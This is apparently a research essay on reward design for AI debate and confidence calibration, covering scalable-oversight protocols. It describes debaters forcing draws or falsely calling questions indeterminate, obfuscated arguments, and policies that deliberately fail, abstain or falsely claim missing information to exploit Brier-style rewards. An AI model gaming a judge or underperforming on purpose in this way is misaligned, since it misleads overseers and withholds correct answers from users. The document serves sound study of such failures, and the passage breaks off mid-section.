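In the standard design, one debater's gain is the other's loss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this as a zero-sum game. Two debaters each give an answer and take turns arguing, and their payoffs, between −1 and 1, add up to zero. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the debaters' rewards add up to 1 instead, which creates the same incentives. This design is meant to give each debater a reason to expose the other's false claims.

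Debate designs usually require a winner. In the basic model of Kovařík and Carey, a random draw breaks ties. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies which rule a judge should announce in advance, but considers only rules under which the two sides' chances of winning add up to one. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Under such instructions, a debater who has to argue that a man of 178 centimetres is tall cannot tell the judge that the question has no answer.

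### The case for leaving a debate undecided

*Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but if the argument is too long for the honest one to find the step that fails, a judge who treats an unrefuted argument as sound will accept it.

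*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a plan by Anthropic and New York University that includes a provision for draws, under the heading "Graceful failures". The judge need not rule when neither side has made a complete and convincing case, so a hundred-step argument can end without a winner.

The training run in the same update did not include this option. A version of Claude 2 argued for each of two answers, A and B, to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The winning argument's reward was the gap between the judge's raw scores for A and B, and the losing argument's reward was the negative of that gap. If the judge gave A a probability of 0.8, the argument for A received ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the argument for B received −1.39.

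One side therefore always came out ahead unless the two scores were equal. But when the judge was close to 0.5, both sides' rewards were close to zero, so even without an undecided verdict, a debater facing a reward of −1.39 could gain by making the judge unsure again.

A researcher said in a public exchange that the team had not let debate judges abstain, mainly for simplicity, but would probably add the option later. If judges can abstain, a dishonest debater wins only if its own arguments satisfy the judge, the honest debater fails to rebut them, and the honest debater's case falls short. The drawback is that the honest debater must also meet a higher standard. The researcher thought abstention was less important when developers care about average performance over many debates and can tolerate an occasional wrong verdict.

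This reply covers how hard it becomes for the wrong side to win, but not what a debater will do when it no longer expects to win.

### Why a losing debater wants a draw

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If a debate must have a winner, a debater who wins with probability w has an expected score of w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. This is negative when w is below one half, so that debater would do better with a certain draw. Unless the two sides are equally likely to win, one of them is in this position.

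A debater who argues that the question is undecidable is seldom certain to get a draw. Suppose the argument succeeds with probability d and the debater otherwise loses. The expected reward is then d − 1, which is higher than 2w − 1 whenever d is greater than 2w.

Suppose a debater has to defend a wrong answer to a solvable mathematics problem and would win 20 per cent of the time, giving it an expected reward of −0.6. If it complains instead that the problem is ambiguous, and the judge declares 60 per cent of these debates undecided and rules against it in the rest, its expected reward rises to −0.4, so training will reinforce the complaint. Wrong verdicts fall from 20 per cent to none, but right verdicts also fall, from 80 per cent to 40.

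The opponent loses exactly what this debater gains, so it has an equally strong incentive to show that the problem has an answer. That incentive should be enough when the answer is easy to demonstrate, but on a hard question the opponent may be right and still unable to prove it in the space allowed.

Debaters still have an incentive to create doubt when the judge must pick a side, because a completely confused judge who guesses at random also gives each side 0 on average. But they have to create more doubt than when the judge can leave the debate undecided. A judge who is 80 per cent sure of A will name A if forced to choose. If a verdict requires 90 per cent certainty, the same debate is undecided, and the other debater gets 0 instead of −1. A higher standard of proof prevents more wrong verdicts but makes draws easier to force.

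The payoffs also don't depend on whether the question has an answer. Suppose a judge who has to choose calls the 178-centimetre man tall 70 per cent of the time. The debater arguing for "tall" expects 0.4 from a verdict and 0 from a draw, so it will insist that there is a right answer. Its opponent expects −0.4 from a verdict, so it will say there isn't one. That claim is true here, but the losing debater in the mathematics problem had the same reason to make it when it was false.

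Kovařík and Carey give an example in which hedging at 0.5 is the best strategy on a determinate question. Five switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. Until the judge has seen all five, the probability of "yes" stays at 0.5. If each debater can reveal only four facts, either one can keep the judge ignorant by revealing irrelevant facts. The judge penalizes each debater for the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief, so the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) is penalized for being 0.5 away, while an answer of 0.5 has no penalty. The problem disappears if a single debater can reveal all five switches. Kovařík and Carey mention that a judge might ignore uninformative debates, but they do not work out how debaters would respond.

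### Judges who state a probability

A judge can also express doubt without declaring a draw. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science-fiction stories in front of judges who had not read them. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could quote short passages as evidence. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent when they heard only one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

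A judge who reported 0.5 immediately would have scored −1, only slightly worse than the average of −0.89 after a human debate. With a single human adviser, a single GPT-4 adviser or two GPT-4 debaters, the averages were between −1.16 and −1.24. Judges in those conditions would have scored higher on average by reporting 0.5 immediately, although they picked the right answer 74 to 80 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds. Their judges were also overconfident when they reported 90 per cent or more.

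The debaters' scores create a stronger incentive for stalemate than the simple payoffs above. Each debater received the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for its side, so the game was not zero-sum. If the judge ends at 0.5, each debater gets −1, for a total of −2. If the judge ends at 0.9 to 0.1, they get −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of −3.47. Their total is highest at 0.5. A debater who expects the judge to end at either 0.9 or 0.1 for its side should prefer a stalemate unless the chance of 0.9 is above 73 per cent.

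Nothing suggests that the human debaters exploited this, and Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. But their debaters were competing for places on a leaderboard, and a policy trained on the same score over many thousands of debates might learn to steer toward a stalemate. A developer could keep the logarithmic score for the judge, where it rewards honesty, and give each debater a reward equal to the judge's probability for its side minus the probability for the other. If the judge assigned 0.9 to one side and 0.1 to the other, the debaters would get 0.8 and −0.8.

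A probability also doesn't show the cause of the doubt. In about 10 per cent of cases, debaters later rated the official answer as totally ambiguous or arguable. The judge still had to predict which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, so these debates were partly about what the writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues suggest that in real use, debaters might ask for missing context before committing to an answer. Asking for context would resolve the pizza question, but not the borderline case of "tall".

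### Changing what an unresolved debate pays

A developer could penalise both debaters for a draw, assign a debater to argue that the question has no determinate answer, or count an unresolved debate against whoever made the original claim. The table applies each rule to the debater in the mathematics example, who wins 20 per cent of debates by arguing its side. If it tries to leave debates unresolved instead, it succeeds in 60 per cent of them and loses the rest.

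| Rule for an unresolved debate | Expected reward for arguing its side | Expected reward for seeking no resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters get 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Both debaters lose 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.52 |
| A third debater argues for indeterminacy; the winner gets 1 and each loser −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| The claimant loses, and this debater is the claimant | −0.6 | −1 |
| The claimant loses, and this debater is the critic | −0.6 | +0.2 |

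A penalty of 0.2 for a draw would not change this debater's choice; that would take a penalty above one third. But a large penalty causes a problem on questions with no determinate answer. Two evenly matched debaters would get 0 on average from an arbitrary verdict and a negative reward for an honest draw, so both would try to get the judge to pick a winner. An algorithm such as GRPO may cancel the penalty anyway. If a group of samples contains only draws and losses, the draws get the higher advantage as long as they are penalized less than losses.

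Adding a separate advocate for indeterminacy removes the losing debater's reason to seek a draw, because that debater gets −0.5 whether the opponent or the advocate wins. But the advocate then has a reason to call every question indeterminate. It should have to prove its case and be penalized for a false indeterminacy claim if it fails, but it should also be allowed to stay silent.

For the man of 178 centimetres, the advocate could show that cut-offs of 175 and 180 centimetres both fit ordinary use of "tall" and give opposite answers. For the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026, it could have pointed only to a long history of failed attempts, which does not show that the question has no determinate answer. For the continuum hypothesis, it could cite the proof that the standard axioms do not settle the question, but an opponent could reply that those axioms may be incomplete, so the judge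 should not accept indeterminacy as proved. None of the debate studies described here trained a third debater in this way. A persuasive advocate might still win when it is wrong.

Counting unresolved debates against the claimant resembles the burden of proof in court. Michael and colleagues suggest this rule as a fallback, with judges deciding a debate only when one side has given positive proof. The drawback is that judges can no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute an argument as evidence for it. Under this rule, a claimant gains nothing from obscurity, but a critic who is wrong can win by creating doubt, as the last row of the table shows.

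That trade may be worth accepting when only the claimant's answer will reach users. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compared judges that heard from an independent critic with judges that heard only a model defending its own answer. The judges could rule an answer only "correct" or "incorrect". The critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings, and in two of those three, the largest part of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy to do bad work, while rejecting a right one mostly withholds reward from good work.

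That difference is smaller under GRPO, where a right answer with no reward can still get a negative advantage if a persuasive wrong answer in the same group gets a reward. The policy may learn to prefer answers that are easy to defend.

### Unproved answers in Google DeepMind's design

Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this burden of proof, although their judge could give only two verdicts. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67 per cent of the problems on its own. Adding Bob closed about 45 per cent of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training on the answer key.

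The judge's instructions set a default for unproved answers in only one case. If Alice relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, the judge must treat her solution as incorrect, even if the theorem is real and her answer is right. The rule exists because Alice might cite theorems that do not exist.

For any other solution that is neither proved nor refuted, each of the eight votes must still go to one of the debaters. Because a flawed argument can end in a correct answer, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In practice, doubt tends to help Bob, who learned to convince the judge by pointing out skipped steps and unjustified claims. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues call the protocol conservative because Alice must present an overwhelmingly convincing solution. They discard Bob's critiques after training, so they can tolerate some unfair ones.

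Both players also learned to challenge the question itself. When Alice trained without an opponent, she developed a habit of declaring problems flawed, and the judge often gave high rewards to wrong answers that used this and similar tricks. Every problem had a reference answer, so this was close to falsely claiming that a question has no determinate answer. With Bob present, Alice declared problems flawed only occasionally, which suggests that an opponent who gains from exposing such claims can discourage them. But Kenton and colleagues do not report separate counts for this habit.

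Bob learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints occasionally won him some votes but rarely a majority. In one example, Alice found two values of x for which three expressions form a geometric sequence. One value makes the terms −2, 0 and 0, which is not a geometric sequence under some definitions because the ratio is zero. Bob missed this ambiguity and made a confused objection about a different value, which the judge rejected.

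Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in preliminary runs. Those runs did about as well as training without Bob or worse, as did runs in which Bob was a fixed model. The researchers conclude from both sets of runs that Bob has to train alongside Alice. This is a reasonable inference from the runs with a fixed Bob, but it does not explain why draws failed to help. The paper does not report the reward for a draw or how often draws occurred, so the debaters may have been forcing them, or the judge may have used them badly.

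### Unsettled subclaims in prover-estimator debate

A critic who has to say "wrong" or "right" cannot give an honest response to a claim that neither side can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob respond with a probability instead. The debate has four steps:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability.
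3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until the claim is simple enough for the judge to decide.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge checks in round k whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier estimate for the current claim. If Alice said that his earlier estimate was right, she gets 0. Otherwise, she gains an amount proportional to r^k if the estimates are inconsistent in the direction she predicted, and loses that amount if they are not. Here r is a fixed number above 2. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. With r = 3, the first three rounds are worth 3, 9 and 27 units, so a win in the third outweighs losses in both earlier rounds.

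Suppose Alice presents a long argument with a flaw that neither player can find. Bob can still give her subclaims low probabilities, and Alice earns a reward only by correctly saying whether his estimates are too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can choose estimates for which her guesses are no better than coin tosses, without using much more computation than she does. Her average reward is then close to zero, whereas an honest Alice with a suitable argument can guarantee herself a positive one. An unsettled argument therefore fails to establish her claim, much as it would if she had the burden of proof. But Bob can't safely report 0.5 for everything, because when Alice can show that a subclaim is true, she can say that his estimate is too low and collect the reward.

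This protection means that the protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has only unstable arguments for it. An argument is *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not have a large effect on the main claim. A proof with 20 independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to be right, is only 36 per cent likely to be right throughout, so slight doubts about each step can defeat it. By contrast, a claim supported by any two of three independent pieces of evidence, each 90 per cent reliable, is about 97 per cent likely to hold. In the comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praises the theory but doubts that it solves her original problem, which was to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones rather than reject both.

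An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof.

The theory does not cover indeterminate subclaims. It applies to questions that always have a checkable proof of either "yes" or "no", so every question has an answer and Bob's 0.5 can only mean that he doesn't know it. If the last subclaim were that the man of 178 centimetres is tall, the judge would have to call it true or false. If the judge answered at random, Alice would have nothing to exploit. But if the judge always called such men tall, Alice could learn the habit and win by saying that Bob's 0.5 was too low. Bob would then learn to predict the habit instead of reporting a borderline case. To avoid this, Bob would need to give a separate probability that the subclaim is determinate, and Alice would need a way to challenge that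 number too.

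## When hedging or giving up earns more than trying

A losing debater can gain from a stalemate because the alternative is defeat. A model with no opponent may also do better by hedging or giving up, depending on what it controls. A judge scores a claim that someone else made, and nothing it reports can make the claim false. A policy that answers a question and then states its confidence is scoring its own answer, which it can make wrong on purpose. ("On purpose" here describes what the reward favours and implies nothing about intentions.)

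### What a judge gives up by reporting 0.5

Under the Brier score, a report of 0.5 costs 0.25 whatever the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses this figure as the mark of an unskilled forecaster. A judge that honestly reports its true probability p has an average penalty of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Honesty therefore gains

0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)².

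Under the Brier score, a judge that reports its honest probability p instead of 0.5 gains (p − 0.5)² on average. This is never negative, so reporting 0.5 never beats an honest report based on better information on average. But the gain shrinks as p approaches 0.5, from 0.16 at p = 0.9 to only 0.01 at p = 0.6. The logarithmic score has the same weakness, with gains of 0.37 and 0.02.

An overconfident judge, by contrast, can lower its penalty by hedging. Reporting r when the true probability is p adds (r − p)² to the average penalty for reporting p. A judge that reports 0.9 for claims that are true 60 per cent of the time therefore has an average penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, compared with 0.25 if it reported 0.5. If a judge starts out overconfident, a drift towards 0.5 early in training may be a correction rather than an evasion. Moving on to 0.6 would reduce the penalty further, but only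 by 0.01.

The small gain matters most when better information takes work. A chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies an expert who must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can toss it today, at a fixed cost per toss. Any proper scoring rule rewards an honest report of what the tosses showed, but some rules make more tosses worth paying for. The chapter derives an index of the expected error under each rule and finds the rule that minimizes it. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) treats a simpler case, in which the forecaster either makes an effort or doesn't, and looks for the rule under which effort raises the payoff most.

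A developer can also have the judge say "correct" or "incorrect" as well as giving a probability, and add 1 point when that verdict is right. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 then gains the judge 0.1 from the verdict and 0.01 from the Brier score. The point alone would not be enough, because it rewards a report of 0.99 as much as one of 0.6. Together, the two terms reward the judge for using weak evidence and for reporting its probability honestly.

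### When 0.5 becomes the best report

A penalty for reasoning can be enough to make hedging worthwhile. If the tokens needed to raise a judge's confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 reduce its reward by 0.02, the judge does better to stop at 0.5, although it should continue if further reasoning is likely to bring it to 0.9. The human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues faced a similar choice, because moving from 0.5 to 0.6 raised their expected score by about 0.03, less than the 0.05 penalty for another round of debate.

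Noisy labels pull the best report towards 0.5. If labellers reverse a share e of the labels at random, a judge whose true probability is p should report 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). With a fifth of the labels reversed, a judge whose true probability is 0.9 should report 0.74, and its gain over reporting 0.5 drops from 0.16 to about 0.06. Setting a target of 0.5 for indeterminate items pulls reports similarly, as the section on scoring showed.

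Some penalties are not proper. Suppose a developer tries to discourage confident mistakes by adding 1 to the squared-error penalty whenever the judge's report is on the wrong side of 0.5. At p = 0.6, the average penalty for an honest report is now 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64, while the penalty for reporting 0.5 is still 0.25. Hedging is the best choice until the judge is about 87 per cent sure. Improper penalties can also encourage overconfidence. If the penalty is the distance between report and outcome, without squaring, the best report is 1 whenever p is above 0.5, so a judge that is 60 per cent sure should claim certainty.

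The score for a missing report needs the same care. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter forecaster on the Brier score. Their strict version gives a response without a usable probability a score of 1, the worst possible. The soft version, introduced to keep training stable, gives it 0.25, the same as reporting 0.5. A well-calibrated forecaster gains nothing by omitting the probability under either version. But an overconfident one that reports 0.95 for events that happen 60 per cent of the time averages about 0.36, so under the soft version it would score better by giving no usable probability.

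A judge scored on its average over the questions it chooses to answer has another reason to give up on hard ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score, and can choose which questions to answer, should skip those with probabilities near one half. If the current average is 0.16, the forecaster should answer only when the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, so it would make the average worse even though it is more informative than no forecast. A developer who lets judges abstain and then compares their averages on the claims they scored would favour judges that avoid hard claims. Counting each abstention in the average as a penalty of 0.25 removes this advantage.

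### Forecasters that hedge and forecasters that don't

Forecasting comes closest to testing whether models hedge in practice, because the models give probabilities on questions whose outcomes later become known. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident. Qwen-32B, for example, was close to certain about events that happened half the time. But with a narrative prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of 50 per cent to events that happened 80 per cent of the time.

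*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with prediction markets. For outcomes that did occur, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the markets did, and some tended to avoid probabilities near 1 even when the market's was almost 1. The prompts included market data, so lack of information is not a good explanation.

If forecasts are too close to 0.5, moving them toward 0 or 1 should improve the score. One way is to multiply the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of √3, a forecast of 0.6 becomes about 0.67, 0.9 becomes about 0.98, and 0.5 stays the same. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports significantly better Brier scores from corrections of this kind. However, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the √3 version to its own forecasts, and the penalty rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Its average forecasts were apparently not too cautious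 to begin with.

These results describe finished systems, and any caution those systems show may not come from a training reward. *AIA Forecaster*'s gain also can't come from forecasts of exactly 0.5, because the correction doesn't change them.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) follows two versions of a model as they research questions and revise their probabilities. One was trained with PPO and the other with GRPO, both reinforcement-learning algorithms. Between its first and last recorded forecasts, the PPO version improved its Brier score on 229 questions from 0.200 to 0.160. The GRPO version grew more confident as it researched, going from 69.8 to 74.9 per cent, but it did not become more accurate. Its score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183, though that change might be noise.

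### How GRPO can turn doubt into certainty

GRPO produces overconfidence through a known mechanism. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict partly random outcomes, using the logarithmic score as the reward. Their first experiment had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own probability of "yes". A very simple model learned which of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, to report for each category.

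With GRPO, the model ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The average gap between its reports and the actual frequencies was 0.24. The gap was at most 0.005 with PPO, with RLOO, and with GRPO without its division by the group's standard deviation.

The reason is easiest to see with the Brier score and a group of two reports. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the model samples reports of 0.6 and 0.9.

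| Outcome | Reward for 0.6 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 without division | Advantage of 0.9 with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (60% of the time) | −0.16 | −0.01 | +0.075 | +1 |
| No (40% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.81 | −0.225 | −1 |
| Average | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.045 | +0.2 |

Without the division, training moves away from 0.9. The division removes the difference in size between the loss and the gain, just as it cancelled the size of the abstention penalty earlier. The direction of training then depends on which outcome is more frequent, and this favors the overconfident report.

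Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. The gap was 0.29 with ordinary GRPO and at most 0.04 with the alternatives. The model picked the likelier outcome 67 or 68 per cent of the time with every method, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

For a judge, the risk is greatest on questions that divide labellers. Suppose 55 per cent of labellers would describe a 178-centimetre man as tall, and each training example carries one labeller's answer. A proper scoring rule gives the judge the best expected score for reporting 0.55. If the judge behaved like the simple model in the first experiment, ordinary GRPO would push its report to 0.99, despite the near-even split among labellers. So a developer can't conclude that a judge's probabilities are sound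 just because it doesn't hedge at 0.5.

### Why a policy may fail on purpose

Unlike the judge, a policy that scores its own answers can choose an answer that is sure to be wrong. Suppose its only reward is the Brier score for its stated confidence. If its answer has a probability p of being right, reporting p earns −p(1 − p) on average. This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The policy can seldom guarantee a right answer, but it can always write "Unknown", state a confidence of 0 and earn the maximum.

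Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards prevent it. They write the reward for a right answer at confidence c as f(c) and the reward for a wrong one as g(c), and set three conditions:

- *Interpretability:* f rises with confidence and g falls, so a right answer earns more when the policy was surer of it, and a wrong answer earns less.
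- *Proper scoring:* the policy does best by stating its true chance of being right.
- *Best effort:* the expected reward of an honest policy, cf(c) + (1 − c)g(c), rises with its chance of being right.

The first condition follows from the second. The third rules out deliberate failure. If the reward for honest reporting were higher at a 10 per cent chance of success than at 20 per cent, a policy with a 20 per cent chance could earn more by writing gibberish half the time and always reporting 0.1.

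Tan and colleagues also prove that a proper reward meets the weak form of the best-effort condition exactly when, at a confidence just above zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails this test, because at zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

An obvious repair is to add a point for being right:

- right answer: 1 − k(1 − c)²
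- wrong answer: −kc²

Here k is the weight on calibration. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward passes the test only if k is at most 1.

With k = 2, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-2, an honest policy earns p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.2, a right answer earns −0.28 and a wrong one earns −0.08, for an average of −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, which is more than the honest policy gets in this example even when its answer is right.

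### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on small models from the Qwen and Gemma families, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their clearest results come from a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question comes with ten text sources, two of them relevant. They removed two sources from every question. Removing two irrelevant sources made a question "easy", removing one relevant and one irrelevant source made it "medium", and removing both relevant sources made it "hard". The policy could also use knowledge from before this training. Every question had a reference answer, and an abstention counted as wrong.

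The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training with each of five rewards. "Log-1" is the logarithmic score plus one point for a right answer.

| Reward | Giving up pays when p is below | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | never | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 0.50 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
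| Log-1 | 0.65 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score only | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With k = 2, the policy lost 16 per cent of its right answers on easy questions, 45 per cent on medium ones and 54 per cent on hard ones, compared with training on correctness alone. The formula predicts this order because the policy is more likely to have less than an even chance of answering a hard question correctly, and below that point trying earns less than giving up. Log-1 has a higher threshold and led to larger losses at every difficulty level.

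Tan and colleagues picked three questions from the last training batch with k = 2 to show the range of behaviour. The policy answered one in all eight attempts, with a confidence of 60 or 70 per cent. It gave up on another in six of eight attempts and on the third in all eight, giving responses such as "Unknown" or "Not enough information" with a confidence of 0.

Two other models also classified the responses from Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3 4B. When the reward was the Brier score alone, one of these judges, GPT-OSS-20B, classified 99.9 per cent of Gemma's responses as abstentions. It classified about 96 per cent of the responses to easy questions as claims of insufficient information, although both relevant sources were still there. Under the same reward on a set of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen 3 4B gave up about 99 per cent of the time but hardly ever said that information was missing.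 The same reward can therefore produce false claims that information is missing in one setting and plain refusals in another.

Under Brier-2, Gemma abstained more selectively, on 11 per cent of easy, 50 per cent of medium and 67 per cent of hard questions. It already abstained more often on harder questions before training, at rates of 2, 23 and 42 per cent. Training on correctness alone cut all three rates to about 0.3 per cent or less.

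Some of these abstentions are defensible, though the losses on easy questions are harder to excuse. When both relevant sources are missing, "not enough information" describes the text fairly, and a user may prefer it to a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a policy should give that answer with full confidence or offer a guess with very low confidence.

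Gaming did not appear in every experiment. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 3B reached 67.1 per cent accuracy with Brier-2 and 67.4 per cent with correctness only, even though it solved just a third of the hard problems. The two rewards also gave similar results on the original HotpotQA. On the harder DeepMath problems, the same model fell to almost no right answers under Brier-2, while Qwen 3 4B kept answering and got 69 per cent right. A developer can use the formula to work out which behaviour earns more, but not to predict whether a model will learn that behaviour in training.

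How often the policy abstains before training may be one factor, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy sometimes produces. Qwen 3 4B initially abstained in 13 per cent of its responses on modified HotpotQA and 3 per cent on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

### Paying for correctness and calibration together

The reward with k = 1 comes from Damani and colleagues, who proved that it favours both choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting the probability, p, that it is right. An honest policy earns p² on average, which rises with p, while a deliberate failure earns at most zero. Their proof covers any bounded proper score with a large enough reward for correctness. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so the penalty for giving a right answer with very low confidence can exceed any fixed reward for correctness.

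In practice, limiting the stated confidence solves that problem. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, the lowest confidence the format allowed was 1/202. With the logarithmic term weighted at about 0.19, a right answer at that confidence still earned slightly more than a wrong one. Accuracy on modified HotpotQA was 41.9 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent when only correctness was rewarded.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for both correctness and calibration on their own version of HotpotQA with missing sources. It answered 62.1 per cent of the questions correctly, nearly as many as after training on correctness alone (63.0 per cent) and up from 39.7 per cent before training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. This improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions,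 where the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46.

The combined reward still gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. An honest policy with chance of success p receives an expected reward of p², so raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in both cases. If the reasoning needed for either improvement carried a penalty of 0.05, it would be worthwhile only on the easy question. The judge's score has the same weakness, but near 0.5 instead of at zero.

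The problem is worse with one reward that Tan and colleagues tested. For an answer given with confidence c, it pays c if the answer is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, so it penalizes overconfidence very heavily. This reward meets all three conditions, but Qwen 2.5 3B solved only 26 per cent of the DeepMath problems after training with it, compared with 42 per cent after training with a reward for correctness only. They suggest that the reward favours low-confidence responses early in training, which are less often right and so leave the policy with fewer good answers to learn from. Meeting the conditions removes the reward for deliberate failure but doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn to solve hard problems.

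Low confidence can also be an accident. In a few runs, Qwen 2.5 3B's stated confidence stayed at about 10 out of 100 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy kept improving. In one response, it wrote that a source directly supported its answer, then gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think it mistakenly used a scale of 0 to 10. Most repeat runs did not show the problem.

Adding a constant to the reward for every answer doesn't change which answer scores best, but it can change whether answering scores better than skipping. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes a forecasting prompt in which a right answer scores −(1 − p)² and a wrong one scores −1 − p², where p is the forecaster's stated confidence. These are the rewards of Damani and colleagues minus 1. Failing on purpose still gains nothing, because it scores −1 and an honest attempt scores more. But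 if a developer gave skipped questions a score of 0, skipping would beat any answer that wasn't certain to be right.

### When "indeterminate" is one of the answers

The same analysis applies to a judge that gives a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, because the judge chooses what it is scored on. In general, an honest attempt earns less than a deliberate failure when p is below 1 − 1/k. The better of two verdicts has at least an even chance of being right, so a judge with two verdicts to choose from can gain by giving an unusable verdict at zero confidence only if k is above 2.

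Adding a third verdict removes that protection. Suppose the judge can answer "yes", "no" or "indeterminate", and has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem that it knows has an answer. With k = 2, its best guess earns 2 × 0.09 − 0.3 = −0.12 on average, while "indeterminate" at zero confidence earns 0. The judge would learn to falsely call such problems indeterminate, and a developer who recorded only the verdict would not see that the judge had reported zero confidence.

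With k = 1, the expected reward is the square of the chance that the verdict is right. Take the hard question used earlier, which has a 95 per cent chance of being determinate. If it is determinate, the judge's best guess has a 55 per cent chance of being right. Guessing then earns (0.95 × 0.55)² = 0.27, and claiming indeterminacy earns 0.05² = 0.0025, so the judge does better by trying, even without a separate penalty for false claims of indeterminacy.

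That result depends on the labels. With half of the determinate questions mislabelled, as in the earlier example, the claim earns 0.28 and a guess earns about 0.07. The judge is honestly predicting what the labellers will write, not failing deliberately, and its confidence looks well calibrated against their labels.

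## How refusal takes over and spreads during training

The previous sections compared the average reward for different responses. But training changes a policy in small steps, which don't always lead to the behaviour with the highest average reward. The policy can end up refusing every question, even when answering the easy ones would earn more. When an AI judge supplies the reward, a policy can also stop answering a whole kind of question because the judge failed to accept a handful of right answers.

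### Why a policy can get stuck refusing

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study the familiar rule that pays 1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They treat abstention as an action that the policy chooses before it writes anything. An internal number v, the "gate", sets the probability a that the policy answers:

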